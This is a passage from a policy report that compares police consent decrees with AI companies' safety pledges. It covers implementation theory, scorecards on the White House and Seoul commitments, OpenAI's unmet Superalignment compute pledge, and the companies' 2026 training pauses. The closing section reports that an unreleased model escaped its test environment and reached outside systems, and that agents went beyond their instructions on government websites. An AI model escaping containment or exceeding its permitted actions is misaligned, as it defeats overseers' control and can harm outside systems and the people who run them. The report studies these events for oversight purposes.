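Court-ordered school desegregation provides many more cases. *Brown Fades* (Reardon, Grewal and colleagues, 2012) compared districts that judges had released from desegregation orders with districts still under them. Segregation gradually increased in the released districts relative to the others. This study has the comparison group that Chanin's lacks, and it suggests that at least part of the orders' effect depended on continued court involvement.

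The parallel with policing is imperfect. Schools can resegregate because families move, without any official returning to an old practice, whereas a rise in police violence requires officers to act differently. Judges also choose which districts to release, so those districts may have differed from the others from the start. In both the schools and Pittsburgh, the decline was gradual, so someone checking after one year could easily have missed it.

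Chanin also cites a closer parallel, Arizona's juvenile prisons, which were under federal oversight from 2004 to 2007. Standards later slipped in suicide prevention and inmate education, both critical to the reform.

### Do decrees do more harm than good?

Police organisations say that decrees cost too much, drive officers away, let crime rise and reward paperwork. Two of their reports make the case at length. *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026) is by the Peace Officers Research Association of California, a federation that represents the state's police unions. Johnson and Kennedy wrote *Police Reform by Decree* (2023) for the Law Enforcement Legal Defense Fund, a non-profit that supports and defends the police. Johnson oversaw Baltimore's negotiations with the Justice Department as a deputy police commissioner. On the left, according to Inquest, people who want to abolish the police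 increasingly see decrees as an obstacle to real change.

**Crime.** The two police reports give the same figures for four cities. Violent crime was 7% higher in Seattle, 29% higher in New Orleans, 34% higher in Albuquerque and 9% higher in Cleveland in the three years after each city's decree than in the three years before. These are simple before-and-after comparisons, and violent crime rose across the United States in 2015 and 2016, at least one of which falls in the "after" period for every city. Property crime in Cleveland fell 21%. Johnson and Kennedy also acknowledge that property crime in the three earlier decree cities (Detroit, Los Angeles and Pittsburgh) fell relative to similar cities.

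Devi and Fryer (2020) have much better evidence of harm. They compared each investigated city with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other cities chosen to match its earlier crime trend. According to Lehman, they found that crime usually fell after an investigation but rose sharply if a viral incident of police violence had come first. They attribute the rise to officers suddenly doing much less policing. They estimate that Chicago's homicide rate was 14.4 per 100,000 people higher than it would otherwise have been. Fryer is a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, the think tank that published Lehman's report.

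This finding is serious, but it concerns investigations, which begin long before any reform is complete. The cause in Chicago is also hard to isolate. In August 2015, four months before the federal investigation opened, the police agreed with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) to restrict street stops, and at least one other analysis attributes the rise in homicides to that agreement. Chanin and Sheats found no significant change in arrest rates after investigations, though Lehman considers Devi and Fryer's method stronger.

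Other evidence also suggests that scrutiny can make officers hold back. In Seattle, officers approached people on their own initiative nearly 20% less often in 2012 than in 2010, as the investigation and settlement unfolded. The number of these approaches recovered somewhat in 2013, fell again in 2014 and was rising in 2015, according to Kelly and colleagues. Court-imposed limits can also backfire more directly. Jefferys and colleagues cite a study in which police shootings rose by about three a month in the affected states after a federal court decision restricted the use of Tasers.

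Decrees are expensive, as critics say. Kelly and colleagues expected costs to pass $600 million across 13 departments, about half of it in Los Angeles, and the Californian federation puts Seattle's costs at more than $200 million. Neither police report subtracts what a city might save on lawsuits and injuries, so we can't judge from these figures whether reform is worth the money.

The evidence on morale is weaker. Officers in several cities blamed federal oversight for their unhappiness, and the 16 departments that Kelly and colleagues examined had gone through 52 police chiefs. New Orleans's police department lost about a quarter of its staff between 2019 and 2023. The Californian federation links this loss to the city's decree, but the decree had started in 2013, and the federation itself reports that police agencies nationwide are about 10% short of staff.

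The critics' best argument is that oversight focuses on paperwork. Chanin largely agrees, describing monitors' assessments as almost entirely about process and recommending that monitors set and report on goals for results. The Californian federation goes further, citing an "academic legal analysis" that found decrees ineffective. That analysis, *Examining the Effectiveness of Consent Decrees in Relation to Police Accountability*, describes its case as a "preliminary argument" based on two cities. The paper attributes the decrees' ineffectiveness to a lack of transparency and public participation, which gives little reason to relax oversight.

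Johnson and Kennedy accept that policing in Los Angeles improved greatly. Officers used less force, complaints fell and the public was more satisfied. They credit Bratton's leadership and a narrower, less onerous decree. Yet that decree took nearly 12 years and cost an estimated $300 million, more time and money than any other the Justice Department had completed by 2015. For other cities they recommend milder tools, including technical assistance letters, which they call potentially "highly effective". The available evidence suggests otherwise. Police killings rose after the letters in Goh's study, and Miami and Cleveland both needed a second intervention.

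Supporters of decrees overstate their case as well. The Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, calls the federal programme effective at reducing force, litigation costs and improper stops, and wants to expand it dramatically. That description fits Los Angeles and Cincinnati, but not Pittsburgh. Interested parties can fund research on this side too. The Justice Department's research arm partly funded Chanin's study, although the results were not favourable to the department. Current evidence does not show that decrees usually do more harm than good, or that they reliably produce lasting improvement.

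The federal government's retreat from police oversight may provide better evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Civil Rights Group Probes Depleted DOJ Oversight of Local Police* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had fewer than 20 lawyers working on these cases by April 2026, down from more than 70 at the end of 2024. In 2025 it abandoned oversight of several police departments where its own investigators had found abuse. The ACLU, which campaigns for police oversight, obtained more than 600 use-of-force reports from departments in seven states. Its report *Regressive Policing Under President Trump* (2026) finds signs that many of the same problems were continuing when the Justice Department left. That alone doesn't show that decrees would have fixed them. But if these departments release their records, which many have so far delayed or refused to do, they could eventually provide a comparison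 group that earlier studies lacked.

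## Why do organisations adopt a reform on paper but not in practice?

Chicago has an acceptable policy for nearly every paragraph of its police consent decree, but has put only about a third of them into practice. Researchers have proposed several explanations for gaps like this, and the right remedy depends on which explanation applies. Extra money will help a police department that can't afford a database of officers' records, but not one where supervisors ignore the database they already have.

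### Many separate approvals

The best-known explanation comes from a failed jobs programme in Oakland, California. The US Economic Development Administration, a federal agency, offered to pay for a hangar and a terminal there so that a private company could expand and hire workers from minority groups. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts that almost nothing had happened after several years, even though the money was available, local officials seemed to be in favour, and there was little conflict.

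Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied the programme for their book *Implementation* (1973) and blamed its failure on everyday causes. Many people and agencies had to approve each step and then stick to what they had agreed. To show how much this matters, the book calculates the probability of getting every approval. Suppose a project needs 70 approvals, and each participant decides independently and only once. If the chance of getting any one approval is *p*, the chance of getting all 70 is *p*⁷⁰.

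If each approval the project needs is 95% likely, the project has about a 3% chance of success. Even at 99%, the chance is only about 49%. At 95%, just 14 approvals reduce the chance of success to below half. A programme can therefore fail even though nearly everyone involved supports it.

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that the same kind of probability calculation supports a much more hopeful conclusion, because real approvals are not independent and officials who refuse can be asked again. If every refused request gets a second try with the same 95% chance, each approval becomes 99.75% likely and the chance of getting all 70 rises from 3% to 84%. A third try raises that chance to 99%. Reformers can also bundle approvals. If there were ten bundles, each with a 95% chance, all ten would be approved 60% of the time. Reformers can seek the easiest approvals first, so that later participants feel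 they are joining something already happening, or they can drop the parts of the plan that need the most consent.

These illustrative figures favour Bowen's side, since someone who refused for a good reason will probably refuse again. But *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the original probabilities either, and concluded that the model fits only one special case of how programmes get carried out. *The thesis of incongruent implementation* (Hupe, 2011) notes that the pessimistic view was still common among policy makers, although researchers had hardly investigated it since Bowen's critique. The calculation explains why goodwill may not be enough, but it is not a sound basis for forecasting how a particular reform will go.

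In police reform, even one approval can delay a change for years. The Justice Department has the final say over every change a police department makes under a settlement, and Chanin found that this slowed all five of the departments he compared. In Washington, the Justice Department and the police argued over how the police should manage use-of-force reports, which is largely why that part of the reform took 84 months. He thinks the delays did some good, though, because the resulting policies were closer to the letter and spirit of the settlements. Requiring approval may therefore slow a reform but also stop a department from adopting a weak version of it.

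An AI company has much less of this problem, because it can run a safety test or postpone a release without asking anyone outside the company.

### Structures kept apart from the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, try to explain why organisations have so many offices, policies and programmes that barely affect their staff's daily work. They argue that these structures help an organisation survive by making it look legitimate, whether or not they improve its work.

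The process starts outside the organisation. Over time, people come to expect any responsible employer to have certain offices, such as a safety or personnel department. An organisation without one looks negligent to courts, insurers and investors, so it sets one up. One example in the article is the No Smoking sign, which the owner of a building needs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces it.

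The structure then starts to hinder the organisation's work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and rules from different sources contradict each other. If the organisation rejected the rules or admitted that the structure was for show, it would lose the legitimacy the rules gave it. It could promise to improve, but that would concede that its present arrangements are inadequate.

An organisation can keep the formal structure but separate it from the daily work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers delegate the work to professionals and don't check it too closely. Goals become vague and performance data disappear from view, so that a hospital's task, for example, is to treat patients rather than to cure them. Inspections still take place, but they are ceremonial.

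An organisation can adopt a reform on paper but not in practice without anyone lying. Staff assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and an inspection would call that assumption into question. Meyer and Rowan write that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent" and may get people to do their best work. Accrediting bodies and government agencies also often accept credentials at face value, because relying on them is more predictable than checking the work.

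These were theoretical propositions for other researchers to test. Job discrimination law provides a case. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American employers were unsure how to comply, and many created equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) reviews research showing that these structures were often ineffective. Some employers gave their equal opportunity officers no real authority to change how managers behaved. Diversity training and networking programmes, among the most common measures, did little for women and minorities.

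Courts still came to accept the structures as compliance, even though no discrimination statute explicitly required them. Employers were the first to see them this way. Employment lawyers assured employers that a grievance procedure would help protect them, and employers' lawyers then made the same argument to judges. Most of these judges had held leadership roles in organisations and had represented large ones.

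Edelman, Krieger and colleagues traced this change in *When organizations rule*, using a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. They recorded whether the judge mentioned an employer's structures, whether the judge treated them as relevant, and whether the judge inferred from them, without asking if they worked, that the employer had not discriminated. Judges did these things more often as the structures became more common. They were especially likely to do them when they had to work out an employer's intentions from indirect evidence.

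Using the same data, Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge accepted a structure uncritically. The difference was largest among liberal judges, who were otherwise more sympathetic to employees. Some of this link may arise because judges who have already decided for the employer cite its policies to support the ruling. The result is still worrying for any system in which an official assesses compliance from documents.

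Federal compliance agreements with goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities did increase the number who became managers. Unlike the structures that failed, these agreements made employers answer for a tangible result.

AI companies seem especially prone to decoupling. Meyer and Rowan expected it where outsiders find an organisation's output hard to judge, and gave research and development units as one example. A customer can tell fairly quickly whether a model writes good code, but not whether its developer tested it properly for dangerous capabilities.

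### Front-line staff and their supervisors

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, social workers and police officers in effect make policy. They have too many cases, too little time and conflicting instructions, and their superiors rarely see them at work. To cope, they develop routines and shortcuts, and these are what the public experiences. A police officer alone on a street decides whether to use force and what to write about it afterwards. On this view, a new rule changes little unless officers accept it.

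Chanin looked for this kind of resistance in the five departments he studied but found little. Patrol officers attended the training, answered complaint investigators' questions and changed how they used force. In all five departments they were slow to adopt the new reporting rules, and some officers openly refused to follow certain policies, but he describes these conflicts as marginal and temporary.

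His examples from the middle ranks are more troubling. Sergeants and lieutenants in Prince George's County had to review officers' force reports to judge whether the force was appropriate, but some refused to say whether it was. In Cincinnati, supervisors seemed unwilling to discipline or otherwise deal with officers whom the early-warning system had flagged.

The contrast between supervisors and patrol officers may be smaller than it appears. Chanin reports that most supervisors complied and that opposition from them tended to be brief, so they were a larger obstacle than patrol officers only in some places and for some tasks. He also measured officers' cooperation by strict compliance with the settlements, so an officer who filled in the new form but otherwise carried on as before could have counted as cooperating.

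Washington's record also fits poorly with his view of front-line staff. After five years, officers there were still not filing most of the required force reports. He blames their leaders, who had organised the initial training badly, but officers' own choices probably played a part too.

At AI companies, the researchers who test a model have considerable discretion over how hard they probe it, and their managers may be under pressure to release it on time.

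### Money and skill

Some organisations want to carry out a reform but can't. A settlement may require a new database, more investigators and weeks of training without providing enough money for them. In all five departments Chanin studied, complaint investigations ran late partly because the city could not afford enough investigators who could work quickly and accurately. Lack of money also delayed the early-warning systems in every department except Pittsburgh's.

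Detroit was by far the worst off. Its police department lost a third of its officers in the decade after the 2003 decree, and the city could not afford to replace them even though violent crime was rising. Officers lacked essential equipment and then had to take a 10% pay cut. The city filed for bankruptcy in 2013. Chanin concludes that wholesale reform was almost impossible in these conditions.

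The timing of Detroit's progress suggests that this is too strong. Compliance doubled in less than two years after the monitor and the mayor changed in 2009, while the city was sliding towards insolvency. It was higher still when the decree ended, a year after the bankruptcy filing. Even if the new monitors graded more generously, poverty alone can't explain why so little happened in the decree's first six years.

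The leading AI developers can raise far more money than any police department. Lack of skill is a more plausible excuse for them than lack of money, because some safety pledges depend on tests and safeguards that nobody yet knows how to make reliable.

### Changes of leadership

A police chief has many priorities, and subordinates work hardest on whatever the chief asks about. A reform can therefore stall without anyone deciding to abandon it. In Washington, Charles Ramsey had asked for the federal investigation himself, but some of those involved thought he paid less attention to the reform towards the end of his tenure as chief. His successor, Cathy Lanier, oversaw it much more closely. According to the monitor, Michael Bromwich, she made clear to her staff that failure would have consequences.

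Timing complicates this comparison, because Lanier took over as the agreement was nearing its end. She told Chanin that the effort to get free of oversight accelerated as the date came closer. Bromwich recalled that the few times he took a serious problem to Ramsey, Ramsey fixed it almost at once.

Support from politicians matters as well. Before asking for the investigation, Ramsey made sure that Washington's mayor supported him. In Cincinnati, after a public clash between police leaders and the monitors, the city council passed a resolution recommitting the city to the settlement. The resolution was only symbolic, but it put pressure on the police leadership. Richard Jerome, the Cincinnati monitor, thought the biggest reason for the city's success was probably a change in its management. A new city manager, Milt Dohoney, had told the police chief that the department needed to change. Detroit,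 by contrast, went through seven police chiefs in about ten years, several of them sidelined by scandal, and its former mayor went to prison for corruption.

Leadership is an unreliable explanation, though, because people tend to call a leader strong once they know that the reform succeeded. Chanin lists Ramsey and Thomas Streicher of Cincinnati among the most successful leaders in his study, yet Streicher's department was openly hostile to the reform for a time. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with the chiefs, monitors and lawyers who took part, and Chanin acknowledges that only one researcher coded it.

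AI companies are at least as exposed to this problem. A chief executive who loses interest in a safety policy, or a successor who never cared about it, can let it lapse, and there is usually no outside monitor to bring it up again.

### Leaving out the people who must do the work

Justice Department lawyers, the mayor's office and the police leadership usually negotiate a police settlement. Ordinary officers, their union and residents seldom take part. Keeping the group small makes it easier to reach an agreement, but those left out may have little reason to help carry it out.

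In Pittsburgh, the police union had no part in the negotiations. It opposed the decree from the start and fought the reforms throughout, according to Robert McNeilly, the chief at the time. In Cincinnati, the police union, the Fraternal Order of Police, took part in negotiating the Collaborative Agreement of 2002, which the city had in addition to its settlement with the Justice Department. The police negotiated this agreement with community groups, including the ACLU and a local group called the Black United Front. Jerome said that having the union at the table, instead of outside and criticising, "helped tremendously".

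Chanin links the more inclusive process to some minor delays and thinks it may have contributed to the police leadership's temporary revolt. Pittsburgh left out its rank and file and faced a hostile union, but it finished its use-of-force rules and early-warning system before any of the other four departments. Washington also left out its rank and file, and Ramsey regarded the resulting opposition as a small, short-term problem.

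If including the union made a difference, it was probably later. Cincinnati's improvements lasted, while many of Pittsburgh's appear not to have. In his dissertation, Chanin attributes Cincinnati's lasting success partly to community support and to a constructive relationship between police managers, the union and civil liberties groups. That is plausible, because a union and community groups remain after a monitor leaves. But this compares only two cities, which also differed in other ways, including Pittsburgh's change of mayor and police chief.

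An AI company can make Pittsburgh's mistake if its policy staff write a safety framework without the engineers and product managers who will have to follow it.

### Unable or unwilling?

Some of these explanations suggest that an organisation can't comply, and others that it won't. Scholars of international law have debated the same distinction in treaty compliance.

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. When states fall short, it is usually because the terms are ambiguous, the government lacks money or expertise, or large social and economic changes take time. Punishment does little to fix these problems, so they preferred what became known as the managerial approach, which meant making each state's conduct visible, settling disputes about what the terms mean, and helping states that are struggling.

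George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states do mostly comply with treaties, but mainly because most treaties require little of them. A government that promises to cut a tariff it was going to cut anyway will keep its word without any threat. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measured the "depth" of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the harder the cheating is to deter. On this view, a high rate of compliance with shallow agreements is almost no evidence that states would comply with deep ones.

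The managerial school and its critics disagree about what would happen if the promises became harder to keep. The managerial school expects that help and clearer terms would still produce most of the compliance, while its critics expect compliance to drop unless the penalties grew too. Either could be right about a particular organisation, and some kinds of evidence help to tell which.

| What to check | Suggests inability | Suggests unwillingness |
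|---|---|---|
| **The missing step** | It is expensive or technically difficult | It is cheap and simple |
| **Conduct before the deadline** | The organisation asked early for money, staff or clearer terms | It kept quiet, or had the money and spent it on something else |
| **What gets it moving** | Funding, training or a clearer rule | A threat or a new leader, with no extra resources |
| **Which promises it breaks** | The hardest ones, including some it would benefit from keeping | The ones that conflict with its interests, including easy ones |

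By these tests, the supervisors in Prince George's County look unwilling. They were already reviewing the reports, and adding a judgement on the force used would have taken little extra work. They may also have lacked the training to make that judgement, which could be checked by training them and seeing what they did next. Cincinnati's police leadership also looks unwilling. Its dispute with the monitors had lasted for weeks when a federal judge threatened to hold Streicher in contempt, and a settlement followed. The threat gave the department no new money or skill, so it must already have been able to cooperate.

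Other evidence fits both explanations. Police departments struggled most with whatever had prompted the federal investigation, which could be because those problems were the most deep-rooted or because officers were most attached to those practices. An organisation that is reluctant to let inspectors in may be acting in bad faith, but Meyer and Rowan would expect the same reluctance from one whose staff sincerely believe they are doing their jobs.

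Leaders who are unwilling to carry out a reform can also make their organisation unable to. If they decline to fund it, two years later the organisation will truthfully report that it lacks the staff. Anyone assessing that excuse needs to check what the organisation funded in earlier budgets, when it still had a choice. For an AI company, that would mean checking how many people and how much computing power it assigned to the promised safety work.

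## How much of what AI companies pledged have they done?

Of the twenty companies that promised under the Seoul commitments to publish a safety framework, twelve have published one. How closely they follow their frameworks is much less clear. No monitor grades AI companies' compliance paragraph by paragraph, as one does for the Chicago police. The evidence comes from outsiders who read what the companies publish, and from a few episodes that employees, journalists or court testimony have revealed.

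### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the eight White House commitments. They scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

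The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores also varied widely across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated content | 92% | Many companies passed only because they make no audio or image models; the eight that do averaged 84% |
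| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do |
| Study risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a government consortium, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every kind of risk on the list |
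| Apply AI to major problems | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The study reports an overall average of 52% in some places and 53% in others, and its average for protecting model weights is given as both 17% and 23%. The discrepancy on weights comes entirely from Palantir, which gets zero in the text and full marks in a chart.

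A low score means there is little public evidence that a company kept its promise. Whether that suggests the promise was broken depends on the commitment, since only the one on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. The eleven zeros on weight security are weak evidence that those companies left their weights unprotected, because describing defences in detail could help thieves, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. The eight zeros on rewards for reporting flaws are much stronger evidence of a broken promise, because such a reward works only if outsiders know about it.

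The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

A company could keep its pledge to reward people for reporting flaws while doing very little. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that, a year after the first companies signed, Google, Microsoft and Meta had reward programmes that technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models altogether. Later in 2024, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment,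 so either the company had widened its programme or a narrow one was enough to meet their indicators.

A point also doesn't show that the pledge changed what a company did. Companies have to describe what their models can do in order to sell them, and would presumably have done so without a promise to the White House. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised the same objection about treaties.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so the extra two months probably don't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The individual scores support this explanation. The six highest scorers were the six early signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for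 AI safety. The seventh early signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later group's average. Signing early seems to have mattered less than being a large developer of the kind of model the commitments were written for.

### Who published a framework by the Paris summit?

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it required a specific document by a set date. The 16 original signatories each had almost nine months, until 10 February 2025, to publish a framework for managing severe risks. Four more companies signed later.

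By March 2025 twelve companies had published a safety framework, according to METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Ten were original signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI) and two joined later (Magic and Nvidia). The companies did better than Chanin's five police departments, which all missed the deadline for their use-of-force rules, but an AI company needs nobody's approval to write a framework. Anthropic and OpenAI had also published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can't have led to those.

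In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the same twelve companies. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Two others had published something different, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight defaulters, which is right if IBM and Samsung are treated as having missed the deadline. The eight include all three Chinese signatories that the paper names.

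Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, pledged in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Neither had done so by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and by then they were 16 months late. Mistral may have written a framework without publishing it, because it has signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models, which requires signatories to send one to the EU's AI Office.

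None of the eight AI companies supplied their missing documents in the ten months after the deadline. They had no equivalent of a police monitor, who would have kept reporting that the documents were missing.

Publishing a framework did not always fulfil the pledge either. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for more oversight of AI companies, judged that ten of the 16 original signatories had not met every part of the pledge. The ten included Meta and xAI, which are both on METR's list. The group gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

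### What the frameworks promise

A company can keep the Seoul pledge by publishing a framework that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the content of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

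The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and who checks the decisions | 20% | 75% | 55 points |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
| Setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% | 22 points |

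The peer ceiling is more informative than the raw scores because a company will find it harder to explain why it has not adopted something a direct competitor already has. The raw scores compare a young industry with industries that have had decades of accidents to learn from, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage. The researchers also work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped to develop the benchmark.

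The gap is widest in governance, where the missing steps are often easy. A company needs no scientific breakthrough to name an executive responsible for risk or have internal auditors check its safety work. Yet only Anthropic described such an executive in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Under the tests for inability and unwillingness, this looks more like unwillingness, although a company may have auditors and not mention them in its framework. Even the best score for setting limits was low, which fits inability better.

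Some of the twelve frameworks may even fall short of the Seoul text. In the version AGORA reproduces, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe", with no measurable condition. For the decisions that would hurt most, such as halting development, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

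Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, so their results don't show whether a company does more or less than it promises. The frameworks also change. Anthropic published five new versions of its policy in 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. *Silent Revision* (2026) shows that companies do not always disclose their changes.

### The 2026 grades

No one has repeated the White House study with newer evidence. The closest thing to an update is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F on 37 indicators. Three of the index's six subject areas correspond roughly to adoption, practice and results. "Safety frameworks" covers what a company has written down, "risk assessment" covers the tests it has carried out, and "current harms" covers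 how its models behave and what damage people have reported.

| Company | Seoul framework | Safety frameworks (adoption) | Risk assessment (practice) | Current harms (results) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published, mostly implemented | B- | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Published, implementation in progress | C | C+ | C | C |
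| Meta | Published, mostly implemented | C- | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Signed, not published | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | Published, implementation in progress | D | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Signed, not published | F | F | F | F |

Companies with better frameworks also tend to do better on testing. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the frameworks are not just for show, but it may only mean that companies with large safety teams write longer documents and run more tests.

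Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which has published a framework, got better grades for current harms than Meta, which has published one and says it has implemented most of it. This is weak evidence against frameworks, because the current-harms grade covers things such as safety benchmark scores, user privacy and military contracts, while the frameworks are mainly about catastrophes that have not happened.

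The statements about implementation should be read with particular care because Anthropic's and Meta's come from the companies' own survey answers, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it had to assume official reports were truthful. A company can also implement most of an undemanding framework with little effort. xAI's framework counts as published, but the reviewers found that nothing in the company's procedures connects a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model, which is the main purpose of having thresholds. They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so its case comes close to paper compliance.

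The companies have made some progress on their promise to the White House to share information. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to tell one another about threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities, and in February 2026 the Forum announced that they had shared such information. It did not say which companies had shared what. OpenAI told the index's researchers that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

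Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta's overall grade has risen and those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen. The index is not neutral, because the institute campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Two of the index's 37 indicators are also whether a company has endorsed that position and whether it answered the institute's survey.

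### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Few AI pledges contain a number that outsiders could check. OpenAI seemed to offer one in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the computing power used to train models and run experiments).

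*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the company's Superalignment team never got anything close to that share. The team's regular allocation, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, was far smaller, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Kahn's six sources, all familiar with the team's work, were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to him. But Leike publicly gave much the same account, writing that the team had been "struggling for compute".

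Even so, it is hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the company never explained how to count the 20%. Suppose its computing power in July 2023 came to 100 units a year. If the promise meant 20% each year, the team should have received 80 units over four years. If it meant 5% a year, adding up to 20% over the four years, the total would be only 20 units. One of Kahn's sources pointed out that OpenAI could also have given the team 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On that reading, nobody could have shown a breach before the middle of 2027.

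OpenAI later described the promise as covering AI safety in general, not just the Superalignment team. It could therefore have kept its word through other teams' work, but anyone checking this would have to decide which projects count as safety. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, for example, is both safety work and product development.

The promise should also have become easier to keep, because it referred to a fixed amount of computing power. If, for illustration, OpenAI's total had tripled every year, 20 units would have been less than 7% of it after one year and about 2% after two. A shortage of chips therefore became a weaker excuse over time, though it may have been a real one at first.

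On this evidence OpenAI looks unwilling rather than unable, because it had the chips and used them for something else. Kahn's sources disagreed about why. Five said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short from the start. Several thought only Sutskever had enough influence to win the argument over resources, which resembles what happened in police departments when a reform lost its sponsor.

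### Delays, pauses and new controls

Companies have also held back when doing so put them at a disadvantage. In the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent, testified that the committee had used its power to delay model releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, accepts this as limited evidence that the non-profit is trying to do its job. A critic's concession based on court testimony is stronger evidence than a company's own announcement.

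Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. In June 2026, it publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. It also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted military use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute.

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are the most visible examples. The first followed an incident that summer in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and reached outside systems. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that on 18 August the company announced it was halting frontier training and moving resources to safety. The halt applied only to the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models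 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also admitted that its safety rules were out of date and began to rewrite them.

OpenAI decided on the second pause hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that it was reviewing cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one case, agents had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

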